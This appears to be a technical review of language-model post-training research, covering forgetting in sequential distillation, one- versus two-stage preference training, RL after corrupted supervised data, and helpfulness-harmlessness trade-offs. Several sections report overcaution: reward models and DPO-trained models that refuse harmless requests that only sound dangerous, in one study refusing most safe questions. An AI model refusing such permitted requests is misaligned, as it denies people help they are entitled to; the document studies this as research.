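Distillation from several teachers at once requires all of them to be available. If the specialists arrive one after another, the student can forget what it learned from earlier teachers while it learns from later ones. Qiu measured this forgetting in November 2026 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five public specialists, each trained from that same model. The student learned logic, math, code, safety and instruction following, in that order, and Qiu then evaluated it on 14 tests.

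Qiu tried two remedies. The first adds a recovery stage like GLM-5's at the end, with a saved checkpoint from each stage as the teacher for that stage's domain. The second, replay, also trains the student on prompts from earlier domains during every stage, with its own previous version as the teacher.

| Model | Logic | Math | Code | Safety | Instruction following | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
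| Student before distillation | 33.7 | 26.2 | 52.8 | 38.9 | 22.7 | 35.7 |
| Specialist in its own domain | 51.5 | 40.8 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 34.8 | |
| Distilled one domain at a time | 42.7 | 32.7 | 61.2 | 39.3 | 36.3 | 42.9 |
| The same, then a recovery stage | 46.0 | 37.3 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 35.4 | 48.6 |
| Replay in every stage | 45.8 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 53.3 | 35.1 | 49.0 |

Safety declined the most. Without a remedy, the final student was barely safer than the model that had never trained with the safety specialist, even though only one short stage, on instruction following, came after safety training. The recovery stage restored about 14 points, so the saved safety checkpoint still had the skill that the later stage had removed.

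Recovery was incomplete, however. The student remained 9 points behind the safety specialist and more than 5 behind the logic specialist, and it lost about a point on instruction following, the newest domain. Making the recovery stage twice as long did not help. Distilling from all five specialists at once gave an average of 49.0, so most of the remaining shortfall reflects how much a student learns from several teachers in a run of this length, rather than the order of training.

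Some of the measured forgetting came from a change in answer format. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, the score fell from 46.7 after the logic stage to 35.6 after the math stage. Math training had taught the student to put its final answer in a box, but the MuSR scoring program looks only for a line containing "answer:". Boxing the answer also raised the scores on the two other logic tests, whose scoring programs look for a box. Comparing scores from before and after a stage can therefore exaggerate or hide a loss of skill.

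The recovery stage added 35 steps to the 104 of plain sequential distillation but required storing a checkpoint from every stage. Replay added 70 steps but required storing only the previous model. The number of replay steps grows with the square of the number of stages because each new stage revisits all the earlier domains. At the same rate, ten stages would need 315 replay steps, compared with 70 for a recovery stage.

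Merging all five specialists with TIES required no training and scored 52.3, more than 3 points above every distilled model. The conditions were ideal for weight merging, because each specialist's change was at most half a percent of the size of the student's weights. When Qiu merged the specialists one at a time as they arrived, the average was still 50.4, higher than any distilled model's. But a judge model rated the merged model's answers safe on only 19.6 percent of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard safety test.

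## Does preference training need a supervised start?

Developers usually run preference optimization after SFT because that order makes training more stable and the final model better, according to *Value Drifts* (2025). The DPO loss gives some reason to expect this, because it only compares two answers and doesn't teach a pretrained model to answer a question instead of continuing the document. After SFT, a model already writes answers and only has to learn which ones people prefer. Single-stage methods such as ORPO are designed to teach both in one run.

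### One stage against two on the same data

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether one merged stage works as well as two separate ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone. In the one-stage runs, they trained the pretrained model with the full ORPO or ASFT loss. In the two-stage runs, they made one pass of SFT over the chosen answers, then one pass of preference training over the pairs. Both routes therefore used the same data.

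The team tuned the two routes separately. For the one-stage runs, they searched three learning rates, four values of λ from 0.1 to 1.0, and one or two passes through the data. For preference training after SFT, they searched learning rates about ten times lower. They also tried each loss with and without the supervised term when starting from the SFT model.

| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
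|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Pretrained | Full ORPO loss | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT | Full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT | ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Pretrained | Full ASFT loss | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT | Full ASFT loss | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ASFT's preference term alone | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

One-stage ORPO scored more than twice as high as SFT alone, so adding preferences to supervised training helped. But training in two separate stages scored another 9 points higher, with the same data and about the same number of passes over it. In the second stage, ORPO's preference term did about as well as DPO, slightly better on one test and slightly worse on the other. ORPO's weakness therefore comes from merging the stages, not from how it compares two answers.

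The full ORPO loss, which includes a supervised term, scored 13.4 when training started from the SFT model and 14.8 when it started from the pretrained one, so the supervised start did not help. For it to help, supervised training had to stop when preference training began.

This seems to conflict with the results of Fernando and colleagues, whose Llama models had much higher win rates when SFT continued alongside DPO. The data may explain the difference. Their supervised examples were GPT-4 demonstrations on other prompts, whereas ORPO's supervised term repeats the chosen answers, which the SFT stage in this test had already covered.

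### Why the supervised term got in the way

Adding ORPO's separate supervised term lowered the score by more than 10 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues had suspected from the formula that the term was redundant, but a redundant term would have left the score about the same.

The sizes of the updates suggest a fuller explanation. Suppose again that the chosen answer has P⁺ = 0.5 and the rejected one has P⁻ = 0.25. With λ = 1, the preference term pushes the chosen answer up with strength 0.5 and the rejected one down with strength 0.33. The supervised term pushes the chosen answer up with strength 1, twice the preference term's upward push. If training then lowers P⁻ to 0.1 while P⁺ stays at 0.5, the two preference pushes shrink to 0.2 and 0.11, but the supervised push is still 1. So as the model gets better at ranking the pair, training becomes closer to imitating the chosen answer.

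The two kinds of training also need different learning rates. The best rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one-stage ORPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for its preference term after SFT, a factor of 20. For ASFT the factor was 12. A merged run must use one rate for both kinds of training, which probably suits neither. But the learning rate can't be the main cause of the gap, because the run that applied the full ORPO loss to the SFT model used a rate of only 1 × 10⁻⁶ and still scored 13.4.

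The best λ and the best learning rate for ORPO were both the highest values tried, so a wider search might have improved the one-stage runs and narrowed the gap. The fact that a large λ worked best also fits the idea that the supervised term was too strong.

### Why ORPO looked better in 2024

Hong and colleagues reported that ORPO made a separate supervised stage unnecessary, but their only strong two-stage baseline was Zephyr-β, which ORPO narrowly beat. Zephyr-β won 11 percent of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, without correction for length.

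Gorbatovski and colleagues later trained the same pretrained model, Mistral 7B, with essentially Zephyr's recipe and data, but searched widely for good settings. DPO's uncorrected win rate was above 18 percent. Much of ORPO's apparent parity with staged training thus came from comparing it with an under-tuned baseline. The best β for DPO was 0.005 on this model and 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, far below the 0.1 in the worked example at the start. On a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best value was 0.05. A developer who reuses a β from another project can easily underrate DPO.

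Such searches take a lot of compute. All the experiments together took about 651 GPU-days, which helps explain why papers that introduce a new method rarely tune competing methods as thoroughly.

ORPO and ASFT gained from tuning too. Neither method originally had a β, so the team added one that scales the log-odds before they are compared. Tuning β raised the length-corrected win rate on Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. After tuning, the choice of preference loss still mattered, but less than the choice between one stage and two. Across eight losses, ArenaHard scores ranged from 13.5 to 21.5. The four that compare the two answers with each other, including DPO and ORPO, beat the four that score each answer separately, including ASFT. Of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, this one gave the widest gap on every measure.

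The team thinks this gap arises because ASFT-type losses keep optimizing pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity it needs for hard pairs. The gap appeared at 7 and 8 billion parameters but hardly at 3 billion.

A separate group, Feng and Pilanci (2026), compared DPO and ORPO in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets, and started every preference run from an SFT model. As in the earlier study, DPO beat ORPO, with a higher length-corrected win rate in all nine combinations. On Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, SFT scored 7.4, ORPO 12.9 and DPO 18.9. They used a different judge, so only the order is comparable with the earlier scores. The β values they list for DPO, 0.01 to 0.1, are above the best values in the other study, so their DPO runs were probably not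 at their best either.

They also tried starting without SFT. DPO then often failed to beat a model trained only with SFT, while ORPO was the least affected by the choice of starting model. That matches the nearly equal scores of the full ORPO loss from the pretrained and SFT models. If Hua and colleagues kept the full loss in their ORPO runs, it also matches their finding that a supervised stage helped DPO but not ORPO. Dropping the supervised term from ORPO, however, can give better results than the full loss from either starting point.

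COALA doesn't help answer whether preference training needs a supervised start, because it never teaches the language model to write. It freezes the language model and trains a small network on top to judge which of two answers is better.

Skipping the supervised stage also reduced computation only slightly in their measurements. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO took about 12,350 trillion operations, DPO 10,250 and SFT 2,850. If the DPO figure excludes the SFT stage, the two stages together took about 13,100, and ORPO took 6 percent less. ORPO needs fewer forward passes than DPO and should therefore take less computation, so its higher measured figure may reflect the software more than the method.

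### How much supervised data is enough

A supervised start can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on seven portions of UltraChat, from 1 percent (2,079 conversations) to all 207,865, and then ran each preference method on each resulting model and on the pretrained one. With 5 to 10 percent of the data, about 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, the models reached at least 95 percent of the score they got with the full dataset. Even these small portions gave large gains over preference training on the pretrained model.

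Below 5 percent, DPO and IPO, a variant that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, did better than most other methods. The team notes that both use a reference model. That can't fully explain their results, because at 3 percent, ASFT beat three methods that use a reference model, though it doesn't use one itself. Every run used settings tuned on the full dataset, so the models trained on little supervised data might have done better with their own tuning.

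AlpacaEval 2 measures how much a judge likes single chat answers, and a small supervised set may be enough for that but not for code or specialist knowledge. The study directly compared one-stage and two-stage training on only one 8-billion-parameter model and one preference dataset. Its largest models had 14 billion parameters, and the team trained those on math. All the preference training used fixed pairs, and the team warns that its conclusions may not carry over to training on pairs that the model generates as it learns. Nobody has published an equally careful comparison at the size of current leading models.

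### Preference training without a task-specific start

Other studies have run DPO with and without a supervised stage on narrower tasks, with very different results. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to turn descriptions of business decisions, such as how much stock to produce each month, into mathematical models and working code. Dynamic programming is a way to solve such problems by weighing each decision against its later consequences. They tested the model on 132 textbook problems, 42 of them hard.

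| Training | All problems (%) | Hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| DPO alone | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| GRPO alone | 23.5 | 14.3 |
| SFT alone | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 40.2 | 21.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 58.3 | 40.5 |

The starting model already followed instructions, so "alone" here means without supervised training on this task. The comparison also favors SFT, because the supervised stage had 113,000 examples written by GPT-4o, while the later stages drew on about 8,100 problems. Zhou and colleagues used the same settings for every variant, although the experiments on Llama suggest that the best learning rate depends heavily on the model that training starts from. They also sampled the DPO pairs from the SFT model, so even the run labeled "DPO alone" needed a supervised stage to produce its data.

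GRPO gained more after SFT than by itself (24 points versus 14), while DPO gained less (6 points versus 10). DPO's gain after SFT amounts to eight more problems, none of them hard. GRPO by itself may have had too few successful attempts to reinforce, and SFT made them more common, whereas DPO used the same fixed pairs in both runs. GRPO took about eight times as long as DPO on the same hardware.

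In one small study, by contrast, DPO did about as well without a supervised start. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87 percent accuracy, DPO alone 89.46, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05. Each figure comes from one run, so the differences are too small to rank the three methods.

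The tie follows from the task. There are only two possible answers, and the correct label served as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. If the correct label has probability p, the other has 1 − p. The loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model, so with β = 1 it becomes

−log σ( log p − log(1 − p) ) = −log p

which is exactly the SFT loss. They used β = 0.2, which changes how strongly each example counts but leaves the same target. Open-ended answers break this equivalence, because lowering the probability of one bad answer to a request says almost nothing about what a good one looks like.

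### Eight wrong sums

In an experiment with RL, better supervised demonstrations did not help more, though one would expect them to if a supervised stage helps the stages after it. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, deliberately corrupted the supervised data for OLMo-2-1B, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters. They sorted the model's mistakes on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. They planted such errors in correct solutions and carried each one through to the final answer. Varying the type, position and share of corrupted examples gave 360 corrupted versions of the data, plus the clean one. They then gave every model the same GRPO training on the uncorrupted problems.

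Counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right, the model solved 43.6 percent of problems after SFT on clean data and an average of 13.8 percent after SFT on fully corrupted data. GRPO then raised both figures to about 60 percent. With one corrupted version, the model had almost no correct answers after SFT but finished within 2 points of the model trained on clean data. Across all the versions, accuracy after SFT had essentially no correlation with accuracy after GRPO.

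The team also replaced the math solutions with tiny sets of three-line examples. Some were correct additions, and others were nonsense, such as a worked answer in which 655 + 115 equals 26. GRPO reached 35.0 percent without a supervised stage. It reached 69.3 percent after SFT on eight of the wrong sums, compared with 60.7 percent after SFT on the full set of correct solutions. SFT took seconds on the eight sums and about two GPU hours on the full set.

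The wrong sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so they must have taught it a layout, with the reasoning in one place and the final number after a marker. The scoring program accepts answers only in that layout. If the model doesn't use it, even a correct solution gets no reward, so GRPO can't reinforce it.

Eight correct sums led to only 60.9 percent, 8 points less than eight wrong ones. Larger sets of correct sums led to as much as 69.8 percent, so the difference probably reflects variation between runs rather than a benefit of wrong sums. The gap between RL with and without a supervised stage shrinks when the model gets more attempts. Given 32 tries, the model trained only with GRPO solved 80.1 percent of the problems, less than 10 points behind the others. It could find most of the solutions, but not reliably. Misra and colleagues tested one small model on one easy dataset, and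 they expect larger models to need even less supervised training before RL.

### Format and domain more than correctness

Misra and colleagues connect their result to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge. The UltraChat experiment also fits this hypothesis, since a tenth of the conversations gave almost the full benefit. In both cases the pretrained model could probably already do the task in some form, and a short supervised stage taught it what an answer should look like.

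The dynamic-programming model needed more than that. It solved only 12 of the 132 problems before training, and its accuracy after SFT kept rising as the team enlarged the supervised set from 1,000 to 32,000 examples. These examples taught it the kinds of problem it would meet and the usual ways to formulate them.

Zhou and colleagues also compared correct examples with varied ones. They built some problems backward from working code, which ensured correct answers but reused the structures of 91 original problems. They generated others forward, with new structures but no guarantee of correct solutions. The verified examples helped more in small sets, but their benefit leveled off as the sets grew, while that of the varied examples kept increasing. A half-and-half mixture did best.

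They later added 47,000 supervised examples from a stronger teacher model and 3,000 more problems for RL. Accuracy after SFT rose by 9.8 points, from 34.1 to 43.9 percent, but accuracy after GRPO rose by only 3.8 points, from 58.3 to 62.1 percent. RL evidently made up for much, but not all, of what the weaker demonstrations had lacked.

That repair depends on a reward based on checking the model's own answers. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no such check, so it can correct a bad habit from the supervised stage only if the habit appears in those pairs. Correct demonstrations matter more for a developer who plans to stop after DPO than for one who will finish with RL on checkable problems.

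## Does a later stage erase an earlier one? Helpfulness, harmlessness and values

Developers want an assistant to help with ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones, and they often collect separate preference data for each goal. This lets them train on one set, then the other, and check how well the model still meets the first goal. Several teams have done this, and a few have also trained on both sets at once for comparison.

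### Why the two goals conflict

Refusals are usually harmless but rarely helpful, and the conflict between these two goals is sharpest for requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) measured the conflict in 54 small reward models, some trained on the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF, some on the harmlessness pairs and some on both. The harmlessness-only models scored the refusal above the compliant answer 98.7 percent of the time when the request was dangerous, but scored the useful answer above the refusal only 5.8 percent of the time when the request sounded dangerous but was safe.

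The models trained on both goals picked the better answer in ordinary chat as often as the helpfulness-only models did, but they lost subtler skills. On a test that pairs a correct answer with a worse but more polished one, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly 65 percent of the time, the helpfulness-only models 23 percent and the mixed models 22 percent. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness-only model into a mixed model moved its scores in one direction, and copying it from a harmlessness-only model moved them in the other. So joint training doesn't remove the conflict between the two goals, at least in models this small.

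Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic ran into the same problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected the data that became HH-RLHF, trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and ran RL against it. Larger reward models handled the mixture better, but the assistants still tended to give evasive answers to sensitive questions. This was partly because of how the harmlessness data was collected. Contractors tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but seldom contained a good answer to a harmful request.

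Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) started from a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. The model answered harmful prompts, criticized its answers against a list of written principles and rewrote them. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ran RL with a reward model that combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. The resulting assistant was less evasive and usually explained its objections.

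Anthropic never trained the helpful model's weights on harmlessness alone, although this method resembles helpfulness training followed by harmlessness training. The team transferred the helpful model's skills through text it generated, including answers to ordinary prompts that they added to the supervised data. The RL stage then rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both of Anthropic's 2022 methods therefore combined the two goals within a stage.

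### Sequential DPO on four datasets

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested sequential training with no first-stage data in the second stage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one goal and then on another, in both orders, and evaluated the model on both goals after each stage. Each stage was one pass through at most 9,000 preference pairs, and the second stage used the first stage's model as its reference.

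The pairs of goals came from four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In HelpSteer2, the goals were verbosity (more detail) and coherence. In UltraFeedback, they were instruction following and honesty.

Their measure compares the trained model with the model before any of this training:

margin = β · ( [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)] − [log π_start(y⁺ | x) − log π_start(y⁻ | x)] )

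with β = 0.3. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin, and ties count as half. The starting model therefore scores exactly 50 percent on everything. Suppose it favored the rejected answer by 6 in log-probability, and the trained model favors it by only 3. The margin is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the pair counts as correct, although the model still prefers the wrong answer. So an accuracy of 66 percent means that training moved two thirds of the pairs in the right direction.

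| Dataset and order of goals | First goal, after stage 1 (%) | First goal, after stage 2 (%) | Second goal, after stage 1 (%) | Second goal, after stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity then coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 51.2 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence then verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
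| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 73.5 | 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 87.9 |

On HH-RLHF, training for one goal alone lowered accuracy on the other. Harmlessness training lowered helpful accuracy from 50 to 38.1 percent, and helpfulness training lowered harmless accuracy to 41.1 percent. When harmlessness training came second, it removed about two thirds of the accuracy gained from helpfulness training (10.7 of 16.1 points). When helpfulness training came second, it removed about a third of the gain from harmlessness training (5.6 of 17.0 points). In both orders, accuracy on the first goal stayed above its starting level.

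On PKU-SafeRLHF, later helpfulness training erased none of the model's harmlessness. Helpfulness training hardly conflicts with harmlessness on this dataset, because most of the answers chosen for helpfulness are also safe. Helpfulness training alone raised harmless accuracy to 73.5 percent. When harmlessness training came second, helpful accuracy fell by 9.9 points, about as much as on HH-RLHF.

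On UltraFeedback, training on either goal improved the other. Training on instruction following alone brought honesty to 84.3 percent, nearly the level it reached after its own training stage. Because the two goals reward almost the same answers, this result is weak evidence about forgetting, but it does show that adding a second stage doesn't in itself damage what the first stage taught.

### Changes that averages hide

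In the PKU-SafeRLHF run that ended with harmlessness training, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23 while helpful accuracy fell. This can happen when a few large gains in margin outweigh many small losses. For example, three pairs with margins of 0.5 each have an average margin of 0.5 and 100 percent accuracy. If their margins change to −0.1, −0.1 and 3.0, the average rises to 0.93 and accuracy falls to 33 percent.

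Bhandari and colleagues therefore also tracked individual pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average log-probability per token from the chosen answer's, without reference to the starting model, and measured how this difference changed during the second stage. When harmlessness training came second on HH-RLHF, the difference increased for only 39.3 percent of the helpfulness pairs. They then sorted the pairs into quarters by how strongly the model had favored the chosen answer after the first stage. On average, the difference fell by 0.093 in the quarter with the strongest preferences and did not fall in the quarter with the weakest.

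On UltraFeedback, the strongest quarter of preferences gained the most, 0.805 in one order and 1.027 in the other. The preferences that were clearest after the first stage therefore changed the most in the second, whether they strengthened or weakened.

The measures sometimes give different results. In the HelpSteer2 run that began with verbosity, accuracy on verbosity fell by 6 points, yet 61 percent of the verbosity pairs improved per token. Accuracy uses the sum of log-probabilities over the whole answer, while the per-token measure uses their average, and the answers in a verbosity pair probably differ a good deal in length. Whether a model appears to have "forgotten" a preference can therefore depend on the measure used.

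### Do the two goals pull the weights in opposite directions?

The second goal's updates do not seem to directly reverse the first goal's, although that would be the most obvious explanation for the losses. Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the two DPO losses during the second stage. The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular. The second stage's weight change was also almost perpendicular to the first stage's, and 4.5 to 16.1 percent as long.

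In the two-weight model from the beginning, by contrast, the gradients of the two losses have a cosine of −0.71 once stage B has moved the weights from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1). If opposing gradients had also caused most of the forgetting in the language model, the measured cosines should have been clearly negative. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the forgetting comes from indirect drift, from a difference in how strongly the two datasets push, or from the absence of the earlier data. They call the evidence suggestive.

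The measurement could miss a moderate conflict. The gradient for the earlier goal came from one fixed batch, whose size was limited by memory. Much of the gradient from a small batch is specific to its examples, which pulls any cosine toward zero. The measurement also covered only the LoRA adapters, which hold about 1 percent as many parameters as the model.

Other limits affect the whole study. The team scored fixed answers instead of having the model write its own, so the results don't show whether it refused more requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's full post-training, so the experiment tested adjustments to an aligned model. The team ran each training order once, with one random seed.

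The biggest gap is the lack of a joint-training baseline. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, a joint run on HH-RLHF would also score below 66 on at least one of them, and part of the measured loss would come from that conflict rather than from training in stages. One result hints that training in stages lost more than the conflict required. The model that finished with harmlessness training scored lower on both goals than the one that finished with helpfulness training (55.4 against 57.8 on helpfulness, 59.7 against 61.4 on harmlessness), so it was not on the Pareto front. However, differences of about 2 points on 1,000 test pairs could be chance.

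### In theory, two stages can equal one run

A proof by Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, says that a sequence need not lose anything. Let r be the reward for helpfulness, g the reward for safety, and λ the weight on safety. The best model for the combined reward r + λg, with the usual KL penalty, is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r/β) · exp(λg/β)

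The product of the first two factors gives the best model for helpfulness alone. If a second stage uses this model as its reference and replaces β with β/λ, it multiplies in the third factor and reaches the same π* as a joint run. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so safety could equally come first.

Suppose a model can answer a risky question in three ways. Helpfulness training multiplies the answers' probabilities by 1, 2 and 4, and safety training multiplies them by 2, 2 and 0.5. Each stage then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100 percent.

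| Answer | Reference model (%) | After helpfulness (%) | After safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50 | 26.3 | 38.5 |
| Careful, useful answer | 30 | 31.6 | 46.2 |
| Detailed, harmful answer | 20 | 42.1 | 15.4 |

Applying both sets of factors at once, as combined factors of 2, 4 and 2, gives the last column. The safety stage removes more probability from the harmful answer than helpfulness training added, but a joint run would also have left that answer at 15.4 percent.

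The proof assumes that each stage reaches its exact optimum for every prompt. Real stages train on a few thousand pairs, often with different prompts for each goal, and all prompts share the same weights. On this account, forgetting comes from limited data and imperfect optimization rather than from training in sequence. The proof doesn't contradict Fernando and colleagues because their theorem concerns an SFT loss, which has no reference model to preserve what the earlier stage learned.

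Wachi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca-7B, a supervised model from 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO on helpfulness followed by DPO on safety made the model much safer and slightly less helpful. The resulting model was both more helpful and safer than Safe RLHF's, which is trained on both goals in one RL run. But Safe RLHF also uses PPO and separate reward models, so the better result may come more from DPO's simplicity than from the separate stages.

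### Joint and sequential training on the same two goals

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, ran the cleaner comparison, using DPO to train on safety and helpfulness preferences either one after the other or together. They started from a Llama 3 SFT model and took safety prompts from SafeRLHF and helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2. For each prompt, they sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers and paired the best safe answer with the worst unsafe answer, where there was one.

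| Training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO on safety alone | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| One after the other, 16 samples | 99.8 | 39.6 |
| One after the other, 32 samples | 97.9 | 34.4 |
| One after the other, 64 samples | 97.5 | 46.4 |
| Both together, 16 samples | 99.5 | 54.4 |
| Both together, 32 samples | 99.6 | 53.0 |
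| Both together, 64 samples | 99.4 | 54.3 |

Both methods made the model almost perfectly harmless on this test, but joint training left it 8 to 19 points more helpful. In the table, joint training is still about 14 points less helpful than DPO on helpfulness alone, which is roughly the helpfulness lost to safety when the model trained on both goals throughout. The extra loss from sequential training is a rough estimate of how much was avoidable.

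The size of that second loss is uncertain. The sequential scores vary by 12 points with no clear relation to the number of samples, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs, and the experiment used only one model. The sequential models are very safe but less helpful than the SFT model, which would be expected if safety training came last. Ending with helpfulness training might have reduced safety instead.

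Huang and colleagues argue that the prompts themselves cause much of the conflict. When a prompt is only a dangerous request, safe answers are mostly unhelpful. More than 30 percent of the model's answers to such prompts got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 did not change this. Training pairs built from these prompts therefore teach the model to refuse.

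The remedy was to merge a dangerous request with an ordinary one, so that a good answer has to be both safe and useful. With 5,856 such examples in place of the purely safety-related data, joint training reached a harmless rate of 96.5 percent and a helpful win rate of 79.1 percent. A training sequence that also included a truthfulness stage reached 99.7 and 76.6 percent. The two runs differ in more than their order, but joint training no longer had a large advantage with the better data.

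An earlier study found the opposite ranking in one case, probably because of how it combined the goals. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 2 models on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF that they had altered to increase the conflict by adding refusals. They compared a plain sequence of DPO stages, DPO on both goals at once, and their own method, SPO, which runs in stages but changes the loss in the second:

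SPO loss = −average of log σ( β · D₂ − αβ · D₁ )

D₂ is the usual DPO quantity, the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, with the first-stage model as the reference. D₁ is the same quantity for the first-stage model measured against the SFT model, so it shows which answer the first stage favored. The constant α sets how much D₁ affects a pair's weight in training. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.50 in ordinary DPO. If the first stage favored the chosen answer, with D₁ = 20, the starting weight is σ(0.2) = 0.55. If it favored the rejected answer, with D₁ = −20, the starting weight is 0.45, so the second stage gives less weight to pairs where the goals conflict.

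Plain sequential training caused severe forgetting. Lou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, and asked it 200 safe questions. The model refused 62.5 percent of them after one pass of harmlessness training and 46 percent after five, while the model trained with SPO refused none.

In another test, they put a different marker in the chosen answers for each of four preferences and trained on the four in turn. After plain sequential training, the first marker appeared in 10.7 percent of answers, the second in 1.3 percent, the third in none and the fourth in 99.7 percent. With SPO, the first marker appeared in 98.0 percent and the last in 83.3 percent. The markers were unrelated, and a model could easily have included all four, so the forgetting didn't require any conflict between goals.

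The comparison between the plain sequence and joint training is indirect, because GPT-4 compared each method only with SPO. At 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged SPO's answers to the HH-RLHF questions more helpful 81.5 percent of the time against the plain sequence and 87.3 percent against joint training, so joint training seems to have done slightly worse than the plain sequence. At 13 billion parameters, the figures were 81.5 and 59.9 percent, and joint training did much better.

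Lou and colleagues merged the two rankings into one rather than simply pooling the two sets of pairs. They put harmlessness first and picked a winner at random when both answers were harmless, which discarded the helpfulness judgments where the model could safely have used them. Liang and colleagues tried a similar single ranking on Llama-3.1-8B but kept the helpfulness judgment when both answers were safe. This method still scored far below their preference vectors on both goals. Huang and colleagues kept each goal's pairs intact, and theirs is the joint method that clearly beat training in sequence.

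### Preference training and the values that SFT sets

SFT can also give a model opinions on political and moral questions, and *Value Drifts* tracked how preference training affected them. The study fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the issue.

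The supervised data largely determined the opinions. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, instead made it more supportive by 0.15.

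According to the paper, preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the opinions much less, though its UltraFeedback figures include some exceptions. Across three topics, DPO changed no stance by more than 0.13, but PPO and SimPO made the model more supportive on climate change, by 0.20 and 0.27 respectively. Both shifts are larger than the one Alpaca caused on immigration.

The researchers traced the stability to the data. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style or length and take similar positions, so training on them gives the model little signal to change the positions it takes. To test this, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and trained on those pairs.

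When the chosen answers supported immigration, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the chosen answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO's KL penalty kept the model close to the SFT model, and weakening the penalty allowed more change. What SFT taught survived later training mainly when the later data didn't contradict it, or when a strong penalty kept the model from following that data.

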